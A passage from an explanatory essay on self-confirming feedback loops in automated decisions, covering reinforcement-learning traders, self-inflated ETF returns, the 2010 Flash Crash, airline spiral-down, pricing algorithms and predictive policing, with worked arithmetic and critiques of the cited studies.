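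### One unlucky trade

A learner can also keep a false belief by no longer testing it. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tell their simulated traders what an asset is worth, so the traders only have to learn how aggressively to trade on it. Other participants place random orders, and a dealer sets the price by balancing the cost of holding the asset against the risk of pricing it wrongly. When the informed traders place larger orders, the price moves closer to the asset's true value, which leaves less profit for all of them.

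The traders used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth. They all learned to trade less aggressively than competitors normally would, and so made higher profits. When there was little random trading and prices were inefficient, they held back as long as the price stayed near the expected level and traded aggressively if it moved too far, which deterred each of them from breaking the pattern. Sellers' pricing algorithms can also learn this sort of collusion, which doesn't depend on a false belief.

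When there was more random trading, or prices were more efficient, the traders held back by mistake. Leaving out the value of future trades, a Q-learner updates its estimate like this:

> new estimate = (1 − a) · old estimate + a · latest profit

Here *a* is the forgetting rate, which determines how much the latest result counts. Suppose an aggressive strategy earns $10 on average and a cautious one earns $8, and the trader has estimated both correctly. It uses the aggressive strategy, but random orders move the price against it and it loses $20. If *a* is 0.2, its estimate for the aggressive strategy drops to $4. It then switches to the cautious strategy, and unless it experiments, it will never collect the results that would correct the mistake. If it had made $40 instead, its estimate would have risen to $16, but it would have kept using the strategy, and later results would have brought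 the estimate back to about $10.

Only bad luck therefore has a lasting effect. Aggressive strategies have more variable results, so they are more likely to produce a result bad enough to make the trader abandon them. If *a* were 0.05, the $20 loss would lower the estimate only to $8.50, and the trader would carry on. In the simulations, too, a higher forgetting rate led to more cautious trading and higher profits for the group, while the amount of experimentation made little difference.

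The false belief that aggressive trading doesn't pay sustains itself because a trader that holds it doesn't collect the data that would correct it. Economists call the result a self-confirming equilibrium. It could happen even if the trader's own orders never moved the price. The same dependence on the trader's own data also tends to work against phantom correlations, because a trader that keeps using a worthless signal after a lucky start keeps getting new results. Those results will expose the signal as worthless unless price impact makes it appear to work.

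The paper's claim about collusion attracted wide attention. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues say their traders have no agreement or intent. The objection to the word is reasonable, but it doesn't affect the explanation of how a mistaken estimate survives. A bigger limitation is that all the traders used the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues argue that firms wouldn't adopt better algorithms, because rivals would copy them and everyone's profits would shrink. This is unconvincing, since the first firm to switch could make extra money until the others caught up.

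### Language models as traders

A language model doesn't usually retrain while it trades. It can still react to prices that its own orders have moved, because the price history is part of the text it reads before each decision. In principle, this is enough for its trades to confirm a false correlation.

In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) had language models trade in a laboratory market that economists have long used because human traders in it tend to produce large bubbles. The traders buy and sell a risky asset whose fundamental value they know. In some markets all the traders were copies of one model, and in others different models competed. The models generally kept the price close to the fundamental value and produced only small bubbles. Their strategies also varied less than people's do.

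This is evidence that language models do not readily chase rising prices, but it is weak evidence about false correlations. A trader who knows what an asset is worth has little reason to look for patterns in its price. The models' training data may also have included descriptions of this famous experiment, and newer models may behave differently.

Other experiments have produced bubbles, including Alejandro Lopez-Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), which gave models roles such as value investor, momentum investor or market maker. But if a model's instructions are to buy when prices rise, a bubble mainly shows that the model followed them. Changing the prompts can also make bubbles much larger or smaller, so a bubble in one experiment is weak evidence of how the same models would trade under other instructions.

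A bubble also differs from a phantom correlation, because a price can rise too high without anyone learning a false relation between a signal and the next return. To test for the loop, researchers could give language models a meaningless signal, such as a random number, and let the models' orders move the price in one group of markets but not in another. If the models came to rely more on the signal in the first group, their own trades would be the likely reason.

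## What has been observed in real markets?

To observe this loop in a real market, a researcher would need one trading system's orders, the signal it was reading when it placed them, and its model's estimates before and after each retraining. The researcher could use the orders and signal to check whether the system pushed prices towards the pattern it was trading on, and the estimates to check whether the model then learned from those prices.

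None of the market studies discussed here combines a firm's orders, the forecasts behind them, and a record of how its models changed afterwards. The Tokyo records that support the square-root law identify the account behind each order, but not the reason for it. Capital Fund Management had both its orders and its forecasts when it measured how its own price impact decayed, but it studied how prices respond to orders, not how its models changed afterwards. Firms keep their signals secret so that competitors can't copy them, and a firm that found it had been learning from its own trades would have little reason to announce it. The lack of a published case is therefore only weak evidence that the loop is rare.

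### Funds that raise their own returns

The closest measured loop comes from investment funds. van der Beck, Bouchaud and Villamaina (2025), in *Self-Inflated Funds*, studied what happens when money flows into a fund that already owns a lot of thinly traded shares. The fund spends the new money on more of the same shares, which raises their prices and its own mark-to-market profit. Investors who see the good return then send more money. (An earlier version of the paper had the title "Ponzi Funds".)

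Most of the researchers' data come from exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which are funds that trade on a stock exchange. They had the daily holdings of 1,146 US stock ETFs from 2017 to 2024. Nearly all of these funds invest new money on the day it arrives, in the same proportions as their existing holdings, so the researchers knew almost exactly what the funds had bought with each inflow.

Suppose a fund has $50 million, half in each of two stocks. Investors trade $90 million of the first stock and $10 million of the second each day. If the fund receives an inflow of 1%, it buys $250,000 of each, which is 0.28% of the first stock's daily volume but 2.5% of the second's. If buying 1% of the daily volume lifts a price by 10 basis points, the stocks rise by about 3 and 25 basis points, and the fund gains 14 on what it already held. A fund that held the two stocks in proportion to their trading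 volume would have gained 5. The difference of 9 basis points is the *self-inflated return*. In general:

> self-inflated return = θ · f · I
>
> I = (A / V) · (sum of w² / v − 1)

Here θ is the price impact, *f* is the inflow as a share of the fund's assets, and *I* is what van der Beck and colleagues call *fund illiquidity*. *A* is the fund's assets and *V* is the combined daily trading volume of its stocks. For each stock, *w* is the share of the fund's money invested in it and *v* is its share of *V*. In the example, *I* is 0.5 × 1.78, or 0.89.

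A fund that holds stocks in proportion to their trading volume has an *I* of zero, however large the fund is. The measure therefore can't detect a loop running through the big index funds, though the researchers acknowledge that such a loop is possible. They accept this limitation because someone who buys an S&P 500 fund presumably wants those 500 stocks in those proportions, and it is hard to separate the price impact of such a purchase from the opinion behind it.

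Investors' opinions could also explain why inflows and returns go together in the other funds. Investors may put money into a biotech fund because they have heard good news about biotech, which would have raised the price of its shares anyway. But good news should make inflows and returns go together in every fund, while price impact should do so mainly in illiquid ones. When van der Beck and colleagues controlled for inflows and illiquidity separately, inflows alone no longer predicted the day's return, but inflows multiplied by illiquidity did. Most versions of the estimate imply that buying 1% of a stock's daily volume raises its price by 5 to 10 basis points, with a central figure of 8.5. The estimate for active funds alone was about 16 basis points. A square-root curve fitted the data better than a straight line, as it does for large orders.

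The estimate may be somewhat too high because it compares inflows and returns on the same day. Investors who see a fund rise in the morning and buy it in the afternoon would produce the same relation if they did this more with illiquid funds. Still, the estimate is close to the 10 basis points that researchers have found by studying institutions' orders directly.

### How investors respond to the returns they caused

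On average, a 1% return attracts extra money worth about 0.9% of an ETF's assets, two-thirds of it within 30 days. To test whether investors respond differently to returns that their own money has caused, the researchers split each day's return into two parts. The inflated part was caused by inflows into the fund itself and into other funds with the same shares. They call the remainder "fundamental", although it also includes luck and risk. They then predicted the next inflow from the average of each part over the previous 60 days or so, with more weight on recent days. The response was 0.75 to the fundamental part and 1.77 to the inflated part. If investors had recognised inflated returns and ignored them, the response to the inflated part would have been zero.

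As a placebo test, the researchers replaced the inflated returns with random numbers of the same typical size and repeated the calculation. The response was −6.2, with a standard error of 12, and they concluded that investors don't chase placebo returns. The test gives little support for that conclusion. Investors who simply chase the total return will respond equally to any two parts that add up to it, even if one is random, so they would produce a placebo response of about 0.9, not zero. A standard error of 12 is too large to distinguish 0.9 from zero.

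In a better test in the same paper, which controls for total return, the inflated part adds 1.0 to the prediction, with a standard error of 0.27. This extra response could mean that investors pay more attention to illiquid funds, many of which follow fashionable themes. It could also arise because the inflated returns are calculated using past inflows, and inflows tend to continue. The researchers controlled for each fund's own past inflows, but they may not have removed all of this effect. Either way, there is no evidence in the data that investors discount the returns they caused.

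These estimates allow a rough calculation of feedback strength, which the paper doesn't make. ARK Innovation, an ETF that buys speculative technology shares, had an illiquidity of about 4.2. If buying pressure gives it a return of 1%, investors will add about 0.9% to its assets, and investing that money will produce a further return of 0.9% × 0.085 × 4.2, or 0.32%. The counterpart of *g* is therefore about 0.32, and the original 1% grows to about 1.5% after all later rounds. With the stronger response of 1.77, *g* is about 0.63 and the total is about 2.7%. In both cases *g* is below 1, so the feedback amplifies the fund's early gains, but the fund needs more good news to keep rising. Purchases by other funds that hold the same shares would raise *g*.

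ARK Innovation is an extreme case. Average illiquidity was 0.27 for ETFs that track an index and 0.09 for those that don't. In a typical month, the standard deviation across ETFs was about 1.2% for the inflated part of returns and 4.4% for total returns. Funds' own inflows accounted for only about 0.3%, so most of the inflation came from other funds buying the same shares.

### What happened to the inflated funds

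If buying pressure raised prices above what the companies were worth, returns should eventually fall. The researchers found no significant reversal in the first 20 trading days, whereas the impact of Capital Fund Management's single orders had almost disappeared after about ten. For longer-term returns, they used quarterly data on US mutual funds from 2000 to 2024. Among funds that had beaten the market by at least 50% in a year, those whose illiquidity was one standard deviation higher earned about 5 percentage points a year less over the next three years. That result comes from only 193 observations, and the number of independent cases is smaller still because funds probably beat the market by so much mainly during a few booms.

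The shares that these funds owned did badly too. The paper calls a fund inflated if it has beaten the market by 50% and has an illiquidity above 1. Where inflated funds together owned more than 5% of a company, its shares later returned about −30%. The introduction gives this as the return over three years, but the chart behind it reports annualised averages, and losing 30% a year for three years would leave about a third of the original value. The link between ownership by inflated funds and poor returns remained after the researchers controlled for ownership by mutual funds in general, by funds with large inflows and by funds with high returns, but the margin of error widened and the link was barely statistically significant.

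One example is Proto Labs, a manufacturer in which the ARK Innovation fund held a 12% stake. Its share price fell from $216 to $50 during 2021, while investors were pulling money out of the fund. This one case doesn't show how much of the fall the withdrawals caused, since the shares could have lost value for reasons specific to the company.

Investors do the learning in this loop, since the ETF has no forecast to update and buys more shares because money has arrived. Investors treat a recent return as evidence about the fund, even though their own money helped produce it. The weight they give to a day's return shrinks by about 3.6% with each day that passes, which corresponds to a memory of about 28 days in Wyart and Bouchaud's model. The study measures the purchases, the price impact and the response to it, but what investors believed is a guess based on where they put their money.

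### The selling program of 6 May 2010

A trading program can also misread its own effect on the market within minutes. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered in little more than half an hour, an event now called the Flash Crash. The standard account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes its main passages.

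At 2:32 p.m., on a day when investors were already nervous, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. Tying sales to volume is normally a sensible precaution, because a busy market can absorb more selling.

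But the program's own sales were part of the volume. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon resold them, often to one another. According to the official figures in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, these traders built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. The staff report also describes a 14-second period in which they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This reselling counted as volume, and the program responded by selling faster.

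A little algebra shows how strong this feedback could be. Let *B* be the number of contracts that would have traded each minute without the program. Let *k* be the number of trades that follow from each contract it sells, counting the sale itself. If everything else stays constant, its sales settle at:

> sales per minute = 0.09 · B / (1 − 0.09 · k)

If nobody resells, *k* is 1 and the program sells 9.9% of *B*. If each contract it sells changes hands five times, it sells 16% of *B*, and at eight times it sells 32%. If *k* is above about 11, its sales grow every minute until it has nothing left to sell. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the first 13 minutes, or 2,700 a minute. At 9% of volume, that means the whole market must have been trading about 30,000 contracts a minute. Nobody has published an estimate of *k*, and much of that volume would have come from people reacting to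 the fall in prices.

At 2:45:28, buyers were offering to take fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's safety system then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stopped falling and soon began to rise. By 3:08 it was almost back to where it had started. Meanwhile, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

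The program was executing a sale, so it had no forecast of returns to confirm, and it didn't retrain. It still had the same basic flaw as a system caught in the loop, because it used a quantity that its own trading was changing as information about the market. High volume seemed to indicate plenty of buyers while buyers were disappearing.

### Was the program really to blame?

The program's selling can't be the whole explanation, because it continued until about 2:51, while prices were rising quickly. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a commissioner of one of the regulators, Chilton (2010) said there was "no one culprit" and pointed to bad economic news from Europe and a shortage of buyers by mid-afternoon. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the E-mini by placing large sell orders he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash.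 He pleaded guilty the following year.

Kirilenko and colleagues summarise several other objections. Nanex, a market-data company, argued that the program always posted its own prices and waited, rather than selling at whatever price buyers were offering, which would make it a much less likely cause of the fall. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who studied the program's trades, found that it used both methods about equally. They suggest that the usual link between the E-mini and a fund tracking the same index may have broken down, so that buyers in one market no longer supported prices in the other. Another group of researchers found abnormal order patterns hours before the program started.

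The evidence also implicates high-frequency traders less than popular accounts do. Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini account over four days and found that these traders' purchases had the same relation to price changes during the crash as before it. The accounts they classed as intermediaries, including the high-frequency traders, never held more than 6,000 contracts combined, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. Kirilenko and colleagues wrote in a 2014 draft that high-frequency traders hadn't caused the crash but had contributed to it, a claim missing from the published abstract. The staff report relied partly on an early version of their paper, so the paper doesn't independently confirm the report.

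The program probably made a fragile market worse. The official account is most convincing about the program's volume rule, because the faster selling follows directly from that rule. It is still unclear how much of the price fall came from the extra selling.

Smaller versions of such jumps are common. Bouchaud describes a study of jumps in which a stock's price changed within one minute by at least eight times the recent average. Each stock jumped about every day and a half, but news about the company appeared only about every three days. Even if every news item had caused a jump, about half of the jumps would have had no news behind them. Prices also stayed volatile for longer after jumps without news. These findings suggest that trading itself causes many of the jumps, though some may reflect information that the news feeds missed. The study didn't look at whether anyone learned a false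 pattern from the jumps.

### Shares that move together because people trade them together

In Lehalle and Mouzouni's model, trading alone could make two unrelated shares move together. Nicholas Barberis, Andrei Shleifer and Jeffrey Wurgler had already looked for this effect in real prices in *Comovement* (2005), using companies that joined the S&P 500 between 1976 and 2000. Joining the index shouldn't change a company's business, but index funds will then buy and sell its shares along with those of the other 499 companies. They measured how strongly each share followed the S&P 500 and the rest of the market. After a company joined, the first measure rose by about 0.3 and the second fell by about the same amount.

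Honghui Chen, Vijay Singal and Robert Whitelaw challenged this in *Comovement Revisited* (2016). Companies usually join the index after their share price has risen a lot, and such shares tend to follow the whole market more closely for a while, whether or not they join. The S&P 500 and the rest of the market also move almost in step, so a small change in a share's behaviour can produce large and opposite changes in its measured relations to the two. When Chen, Singal and Whitelaw compared new members with similar shares that hadn't joined, and measured each relation separately, almost all the effect disappeared.

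Robin Greenwood's *Excess Comovement of Stock Returns* (2008) avoids part of this problem by comparing shares that are all in Japan's Nikkei 225 index. The Nikkei gives more weight to shares with higher prices, even if the company is small, so index investors trade some companies far too heavily for their size. Those shares moved more closely with the rest of the index. Index trading therefore probably creates some comovement, but the original S&P 500 figures for it are almost certainly too high.

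Investors who confused two ticker symbols provide a cleaner example. In the 1990s, the telephone company MCI Communications traded under the symbol MCIC, while MCI belonged to MassMutual Corporate Investors, a fund that mainly held corporate debt. In *Massively Confused Investors Making Conspicuously Ignorant Choices* (2001), Michael Rashes found that their daily trading volumes had a correlation of about 0.56 and that their returns also moved together over short periods. The fund's price usually recovered within several days. There is no sensible economic reason for a debt fund's price to react to news about a telephone company, so some investors must have been trading the fund by mistake.

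This is good evidence that orders with no relevant information can move a price, at least for a small fund with few traders. A program that had noticed the pattern, though, would have found a real correlation, because confused investors would have kept producing it whether or not the program traded. So *b* was above zero for as long as the confusion lasted.

### Did Anne Hathaway move Berkshire Hathaway?

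In 2011 the film-maker Dan Mirvish suggested in the Huffington Post that trading programs were mistaking news about the actress Anne Hathaway for news about Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company. He listed six dates from 2008 to 2010 when she had a film opening or other publicity and Berkshire's shares rose, by 0.25% to 2.61%. The shares also rose 2.94% on the Monday after she co-hosted the Oscars in February 2011.

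The Oscars example is the easiest to explain. Berkshire published its annual results on Saturday, the day before the ceremony, so investors could first trade on them on Monday. Berkshire also rose 0.7% when *Alice in Wonderland* opened and 1.6% when *Love and Other Drugs* opened, but the S&P 500 rose about 1.4% and 1.5% on those days. The list also matches dates loosely. *Bride Wars* opened on a Friday, but the list uses Berkshire's gain on the Monday before. It also leaves out any days when Hathaway was in the news and Berkshire fell, which is the same multiple-testing problem applied to days instead of signals.

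The size of the rises is another reason for doubt. If Berkshire's daily volatility is 1%, the square-root law with a *Y* of 1 implies that programs misreading headlines would have to buy a full day's trading volume to raise the price by 1%, and more than eight days' volume to raise it by 2.94%. The law isn't reliable for orders that large, but a few such programs clearly couldn't place them. They could perhaps raise the price by 0.25%, which would take about 6% of a day's volume, but nobody could distinguish that from an ordinary day's movement.

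A program could confuse the two names, much as people confused MCI and MCIC. For this to be a case of the loop, the program would also have to learn from its own purchases that film news predicts Berkshire's returns. The anecdote includes no trading records, so it offers no evidence that any program even bought the shares.

### August 2007 and Knight Capital

*Crowding* means that many traders hold or trade the same positions for similar reasons. The best-known example is from the second week of August 2007, when funds that choose shares by computer lost enormous amounts over three days, although the market as a whole was fairly calm. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo couldn't see the funds' holdings, so in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* they simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind, which buys shares that have just done worse than average and bets against those that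 have done better. The simulated strategy lost 6.85% from Tuesday to Thursday and gained 5.92% on Friday.

Khandani and Lo think that at least one large fund closed its positions quickly, perhaps to cover losses elsewhere. Its sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds also owned, and its purchases raised the prices of shares they were betting against. Those funds then had to reduce their own positions, which increased everyone's losses. The quick rebound fits this explanation well, because prices that had moved on real news would probably have stayed where they were. But Khandani and Lo inferred this explanation from prices, and they present it as a hypothesis.

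August 2007 shows how traders using similar signals can hurt one another through prices without knowing who the others are. It isn't an example of a false correlation confirming itself, because the trades during those three days made the funds' signals look wrong. A program that retrained on Thursday night might have abandoned those signals just before the recovery. Over the longer term, the simulated strategy's average profit fell from 1.38% a day in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, as we would expect if competitors' trades were gradually eliminating a real pattern. Khandani and Lo suggest that funds borrowed more to make up for shrinking profits, which would have left them less able to survive a bad week.

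The loop is more likely to have operated in the years before the crisis. As more money went into the same positions, each fund's purchases would have raised the others' mark-to-market profits, much as ETFs that hold the same shares inflate one another's returns. Those profits could then have attracted still more money. Van der Beck and colleagues mention August 2007 as a possible result of return chasing and price impact, but they don't test this.

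Knight Capital's loss in 2012 was a different kind of failure, though it often appears in the same lists of algorithmic disasters. Knight was a US brokerage firm that handled a large share of the country's stock orders. In preparation for 1 August, its staff installed new software on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still had an old, disused function, which the new orders accidentally switched on. This function no longer tracked how many shares it had traded, so it kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, it made some 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

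The faulty program moved prices, but it did not use a signal, estimate anything or learn from the results. It would have kept sending the same orders even if they had not affected prices.

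## Where else do automated decisions confirm their own errors?

Suppose a bank's software predicts that an applicant will probably default on a loan. The bank charges a higher interest rate to cover the risk, which changes the outcome itself, because the applicant can't afford the higher payments and defaults. If the bank had refused the loan instead, it would have changed only which outcomes get into its records, and nobody would learn whether the prediction was right. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) uses lending to illustrate both kinds of feedback.

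A trading program that confirms a false correlation changes the outcome itself, because its orders move the price. In other automated systems, the problem is often only in the records, which is usually easier to fix. A bank could approve a few risky loans at the normal rate and see how many people repay. But once it has charged someone a higher rate, its records can't show whether that person would have repaid at the normal one.

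### Cheap seats that hide the demand for expensive ones

Airlines sell similar seats on the same flight at different fares. They stop selling cheap tickets when a certain number of seats remain, and keep those seats for customers who will pay more. This number is the *protection level*. A standard formula, Littlewood's rule, chooses the lowest level that satisfies:

> chance that high-fare demand fits within the protected seats ≥ 1 − (low fare / high fare)

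If the fares are 400 and 100, the right-hand side is 75%, so the airline protects enough seats to cover high-fare demand on three flights out of four.

The rule assumes that different people buy expensive and cheap tickets, but many customers will pay the high fare only if the low one is unavailable. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006), in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, show what can happen when an airline ignores this and forecasts high-fare demand from past high-fare sales. Cheap seats reduce the number of expensive tickets sold, so the forecast falls and the airline offers more cheap seats on the next flight.

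*The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Eijken, 2009), a student thesis based on earlier work, gives the example of a plane with 60 seats. Every flight attracts 50 customers, all willing to pay 400. The airline starts with the best possible policy, protecting all 60 seats.

| Flight | Seats protected | Sold at 400 | Sold at 100 | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 20,000 |
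| 2–4 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 17,000 |
| 5–16 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 14,000 |
| 17–64 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 11,000 |
| 65–256 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 8,000 |
| 257 onwards | 10, later 0 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |

On the first flight, the airline sells 50 tickets at 400, so it protects 50 seats on the second and offers the other 10 at the low fare. The first ten customers take them, and only 40 people pay 400. With 50 and 40 on record, the airline still needs 50 seats to cover three flights out of four, so it keeps protecting 50 until it has recorded 40 three times. It then protects only 40 seats, and sales at 400 fall again.

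In the end, the airline sells every ticket for 100 to people who would have paid 400. Its forecast of zero high-fare demand matches its sales exactly, so the model is performatively stable.

Each stage lasts about four times as long as the one before, because the forecast doesn't drop until the older, higher figures make up only a quarter of the record. If the airline used only the latest flight, revenue would reach its lowest point on the sixth. Keeping old data slows the damage here because it preserves evidence from before the error took hold, whereas in the trading program it preserved a false pattern.

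With a forecast based only on the latest flight, the arithmetic is very simple:

> next protection level = current protection level − empty seats

Every protected seat adds one expensive ticket to the record, so the feedback strength *g* is 1. At that strength nothing corrects the estimate, and the ten empty seats lower it by ten every time until it reaches zero. If 70 people wanted the 60 seats, the protection level would instead rise to the correct value, as long as the airline counted the customers it turned away. If it counted only tickets sold, the protection level would stay where it started.

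A wrong model can therefore do more harm when the airline keeps updating it. Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), in a conference paper with the same title as their later article, simulated a 100-seat plane with fares of 1 and 0.7. On average, 50 customers who would buy only cheap tickets arrived first, then 50 flexible ones, then 50 who would buy only expensive tickets. The airline's model left out the flexible customers and split everyone evenly between the other two groups. Without updating, this model would protect 70 seats for expensive tickets and earn about 91 per flight, compared with about 97 for the best policy. (The revenue figures are rough calculations from the paper's assumptions.) When the airline updated the model after each flight, the protection level fell to the worst possible value in the simulations, where revenue is about 70. A manager who checked only for empty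 seats would have missed the loss, because the plane would have been full.

One correction is to model how customers choose between fares. Eijken tested a version of a common seat-allocation method that allows for customers switching between fares, and found that it reduced the spiral but didn't eliminate it. *Revenue Optimization with Price-Sensitive and Interdependent Demand* (2025) presents models with the same aim that don't treat the fare classes as separate. An airline could also close the cheap fares on a few randomly chosen flights. In Eijken's example, each of these flights would sell 50 tickets at 400 again. But one high figure among hundreds of low ones wouldn't change a forecast that ignores the top quarter of the record, so the airline would have to give these test flights extra weight.

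Shops can fall into the same spiral when they run out of stock. A shop that sells all 20 of its umbrellas records sales of 20, even if 35 people wanted one. A forecast based on sales will then be too low, and so will the next order. *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) simulates this and proposes a Tobit model, which treats sales on a sold-out day as a minimum for demand. The paper also describes the simulated collapse as unrealistic, because any inventory manager would step in.

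The same objection applies to airlines. Kleywegt and colleagues mention that some practitioners know about the effect, but the evidence here consists of theorems and simulations, not airline records. A fall in revenue from 20,000 to 5,000 would surely attract attention, but a fall to 17,000 might not, especially if weak demand in the airline's own forecasts seemed to explain it.

### Shops that misread their customers

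The closest relative of a phantom correlation in trading comes from online shops whose software experiments with prices. Suppose that two shops sell similar products, and that each one's daily sales are:

> sales = 100 − 2 · own price + rival's price

For simplicity, the products cost nothing to supply. If both shops know this formula and compete, each will charge 33.3 and earn about 2,222 a day.

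Now suppose that each shop's software ignores the rival's price. It tries different prices, records the sales, and fits a straight line. If the rival's price is unrelated to its own, this works well, and the software will correctly find that raising the price by 1 loses two sales. But if the rival's price tends to go up by *k* whenever the shop's own price goes up by 1, the software will find:

> estimated effect of own price = −2 + k

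Statisticians call this *omitted-variable bias*. The software attributes to the shop's own price an effect that partly comes from the rival's price. Customers then seem less sensitive to price than they are, so both shops charge more. The price settles at 40 if *k* is 0.5 and at 50 if *k* is 1. At 50, which is what a single owner of both shops would charge, each shop earns 2,500.

*Algorithmic Collusion* (2021), by Karsten Hansen, Kanishka Misra and Mallesh Pai, offers one explanation of why prices can move together when nobody has arranged it. In its model, each shop's algorithm uses the results so far to choose the next price to test. When sales contain little random noise, similar algorithms get similar results and end up testing similar prices at the same time. When there is a lot of noise, the tests stay unrelated and prices end up near the competitive level. More precise data, which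 we would normally expect to help, therefore make the error worse.

*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) finds that shops can end up with prices above the competitive level even if they don't start with similar experiments. They first explore prices independently, then set the prices their estimates suggest are best. In this second phase, their price movements can become positively correlated, which biases the next estimates. High prices also persist in the paper's simulations with more realistic demand, different products and unequal costs. The result depends on every shop's model ignoring its competitors' prices.

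As in the trading case, the shop's data is missing a variable. The trading program's record leaves out the effect of its own orders, and the shop's record leaves out the rival's price, which is correlated with the shop's own. In both cases the estimate fits the data well, and more data of the same kind won't correct it. The shop's error is less extreme, because its price does affect its sales and the software gets only the size of that effect wrong.

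The essential assumption is also the easiest to challenge, because competitors' prices are often public and a shop could add them to its model. This helps if the shop's price and its competitors' prices sometimes move separately. If they always move together, the shop can't use the model to work out which one caused a change in sales, and it needs new experiments.

*Competitive Demand Learning* (2020) proposes an algorithm for firms that set prices non-cooperatively but coordinate their price experiments. If two shops took turns, for example, each could test its own price while the other's stayed still. But if they agreed to test the same prices on the same days, they would deliberately create the bias. Regulators might reasonably object to competitors coordinating their prices, even for a test. A shop can avoid this issue by adding small random changes to its own price. As long as the rival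 doesn't react to them, these changes will be unrelated to the rival's price, so the shop can use them to measure the true effect of −2.

### Patrols that find crime where they look

Police record some crimes because victims report them, and others because officers happen to be there. If software sends officers to places with many recorded crimes, they will find more crimes in those places and add them to the records. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues study this using an urn model from probability theory in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017).

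Imagine an urn with a ball for every crime on record, red for area A and black for area B. Each morning, the police draw a ball, send their only officer to the matching area, and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. Suppose for now that nobody reports any crimes and that patrols don't deter any.

If the two areas have the same crime rate, the urn still doesn't settle on an equal split of patrols. Starting with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely, including 90% to 10%. With ten balls of each colour, each area's share typically ends up about 11 percentage points from 50%. New records have, on average, the same mix as old ones, so *g* is again exactly 1, and an early imbalance that arises by chance becomes permanent.

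If the crime rates differ, even slightly, the result looks worse. Suppose that an officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. The chance that the next new ball is black is:

> 11 · black / (10 · red + 11 · black)

With equal numbers of black and red balls, the chance that the next ball added is black is 52.4%, which is also B's fair share of the patrols. But with 90 black balls and 10 red ones, the chance is 90.8%, slightly above the 90% of balls that are already black, so the imbalance tends to grow. Ensign and colleagues prove that in this urn model, every patrol eventually goes to B.

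Black balls take over eventually, but very slowly. The number of red balls grows roughly as the number of black balls to the power of 10/11, so the number of black balls has to increase about 2,000-fold for the ratio of black to red to double. An urn that started with ten balls of each colour would typically need nearly 800 years of daily patrols to reach two black balls for every red one. For areas this similar, chance in the early draws is a much bigger problem than the eventual takeover.

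The takeover is faster when crime rates differ more and old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated pairs of neighbourhoods in Oakland, California, using police records and survey-based estimates of drug use. In one pair, police had recorded 609 incidents in the first neighbourhood and 7 in the second, although estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the first. Based on estimated drug use, the first neighbourhood should have received 61% of the patrols, but it started with 99% of the balls and ended up with nearly all the patrols.

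Victims' reports weaken the loop considerably, because people call the police whether or not an officer is nearby. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, if victims' reports arrive at the true rates and count as much as officers' discoveries, the formula in the paper gives B 53.6% of the patrols in the long run, close to its fair share of 52.4%. For the two Oakland neighbourhoods, it gives the first about 66%, compared with a fair share of 61%. Ensign and colleagues emphasise that reports don't remove the error completely, but by their formula reports remove most of it. However, their simulations of PredPol, a commercial program that predicted crime from past incidents, still showed signs of runaway feedback when the data included many reported crimes.

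The proposed correction discards some of the discovered crimes before they are entered into the software. If B gets 90% of the patrols, the police keep only 10% of the crimes that officers discover there, and 90% of those they discover in A. B then contributes 0.9 × 0.1 × 11% and A contributes 0.1 × 0.9 × 10%, so the new records have the correct ratio of 11 to 10. This doesn't require access to the software's code. In the simulations, it brought PredPol's patrols close to the right proportions on average, though they still varied a lot between runs.

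The correction can't help with an area that officers never visit, since there are no discoveries there to keep. It also requires that officers find crimes, and victims report them, in proportion to the true crime rates. Ensign and colleagues admit this is doubtful, because reporting varies by area and type of crime. If patrols prevent crime, they change outcomes as well as records, which the urn model doesn't account for.

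Evidence from real policing is harder to interpret. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) cites a 2021 investigation which found that PredPol disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods and largely avoided white ones. This would be a serious problem whatever the cause, but uneven reporting or real differences in crime could produce the same pattern without any feedback. The Oakland simulation used drug offences, which police mostly discover by looking for them. The feedback should be much weaker for burglary and car theft, which victims usually report.

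The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020, citing cost. The company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. Neither event shows whether the program had been learning from patrols it had itself directed. Finding out would require comparing its predictions with crime in places where officers had patrolled at random.

### A medical model that becomes more accurate as patients die

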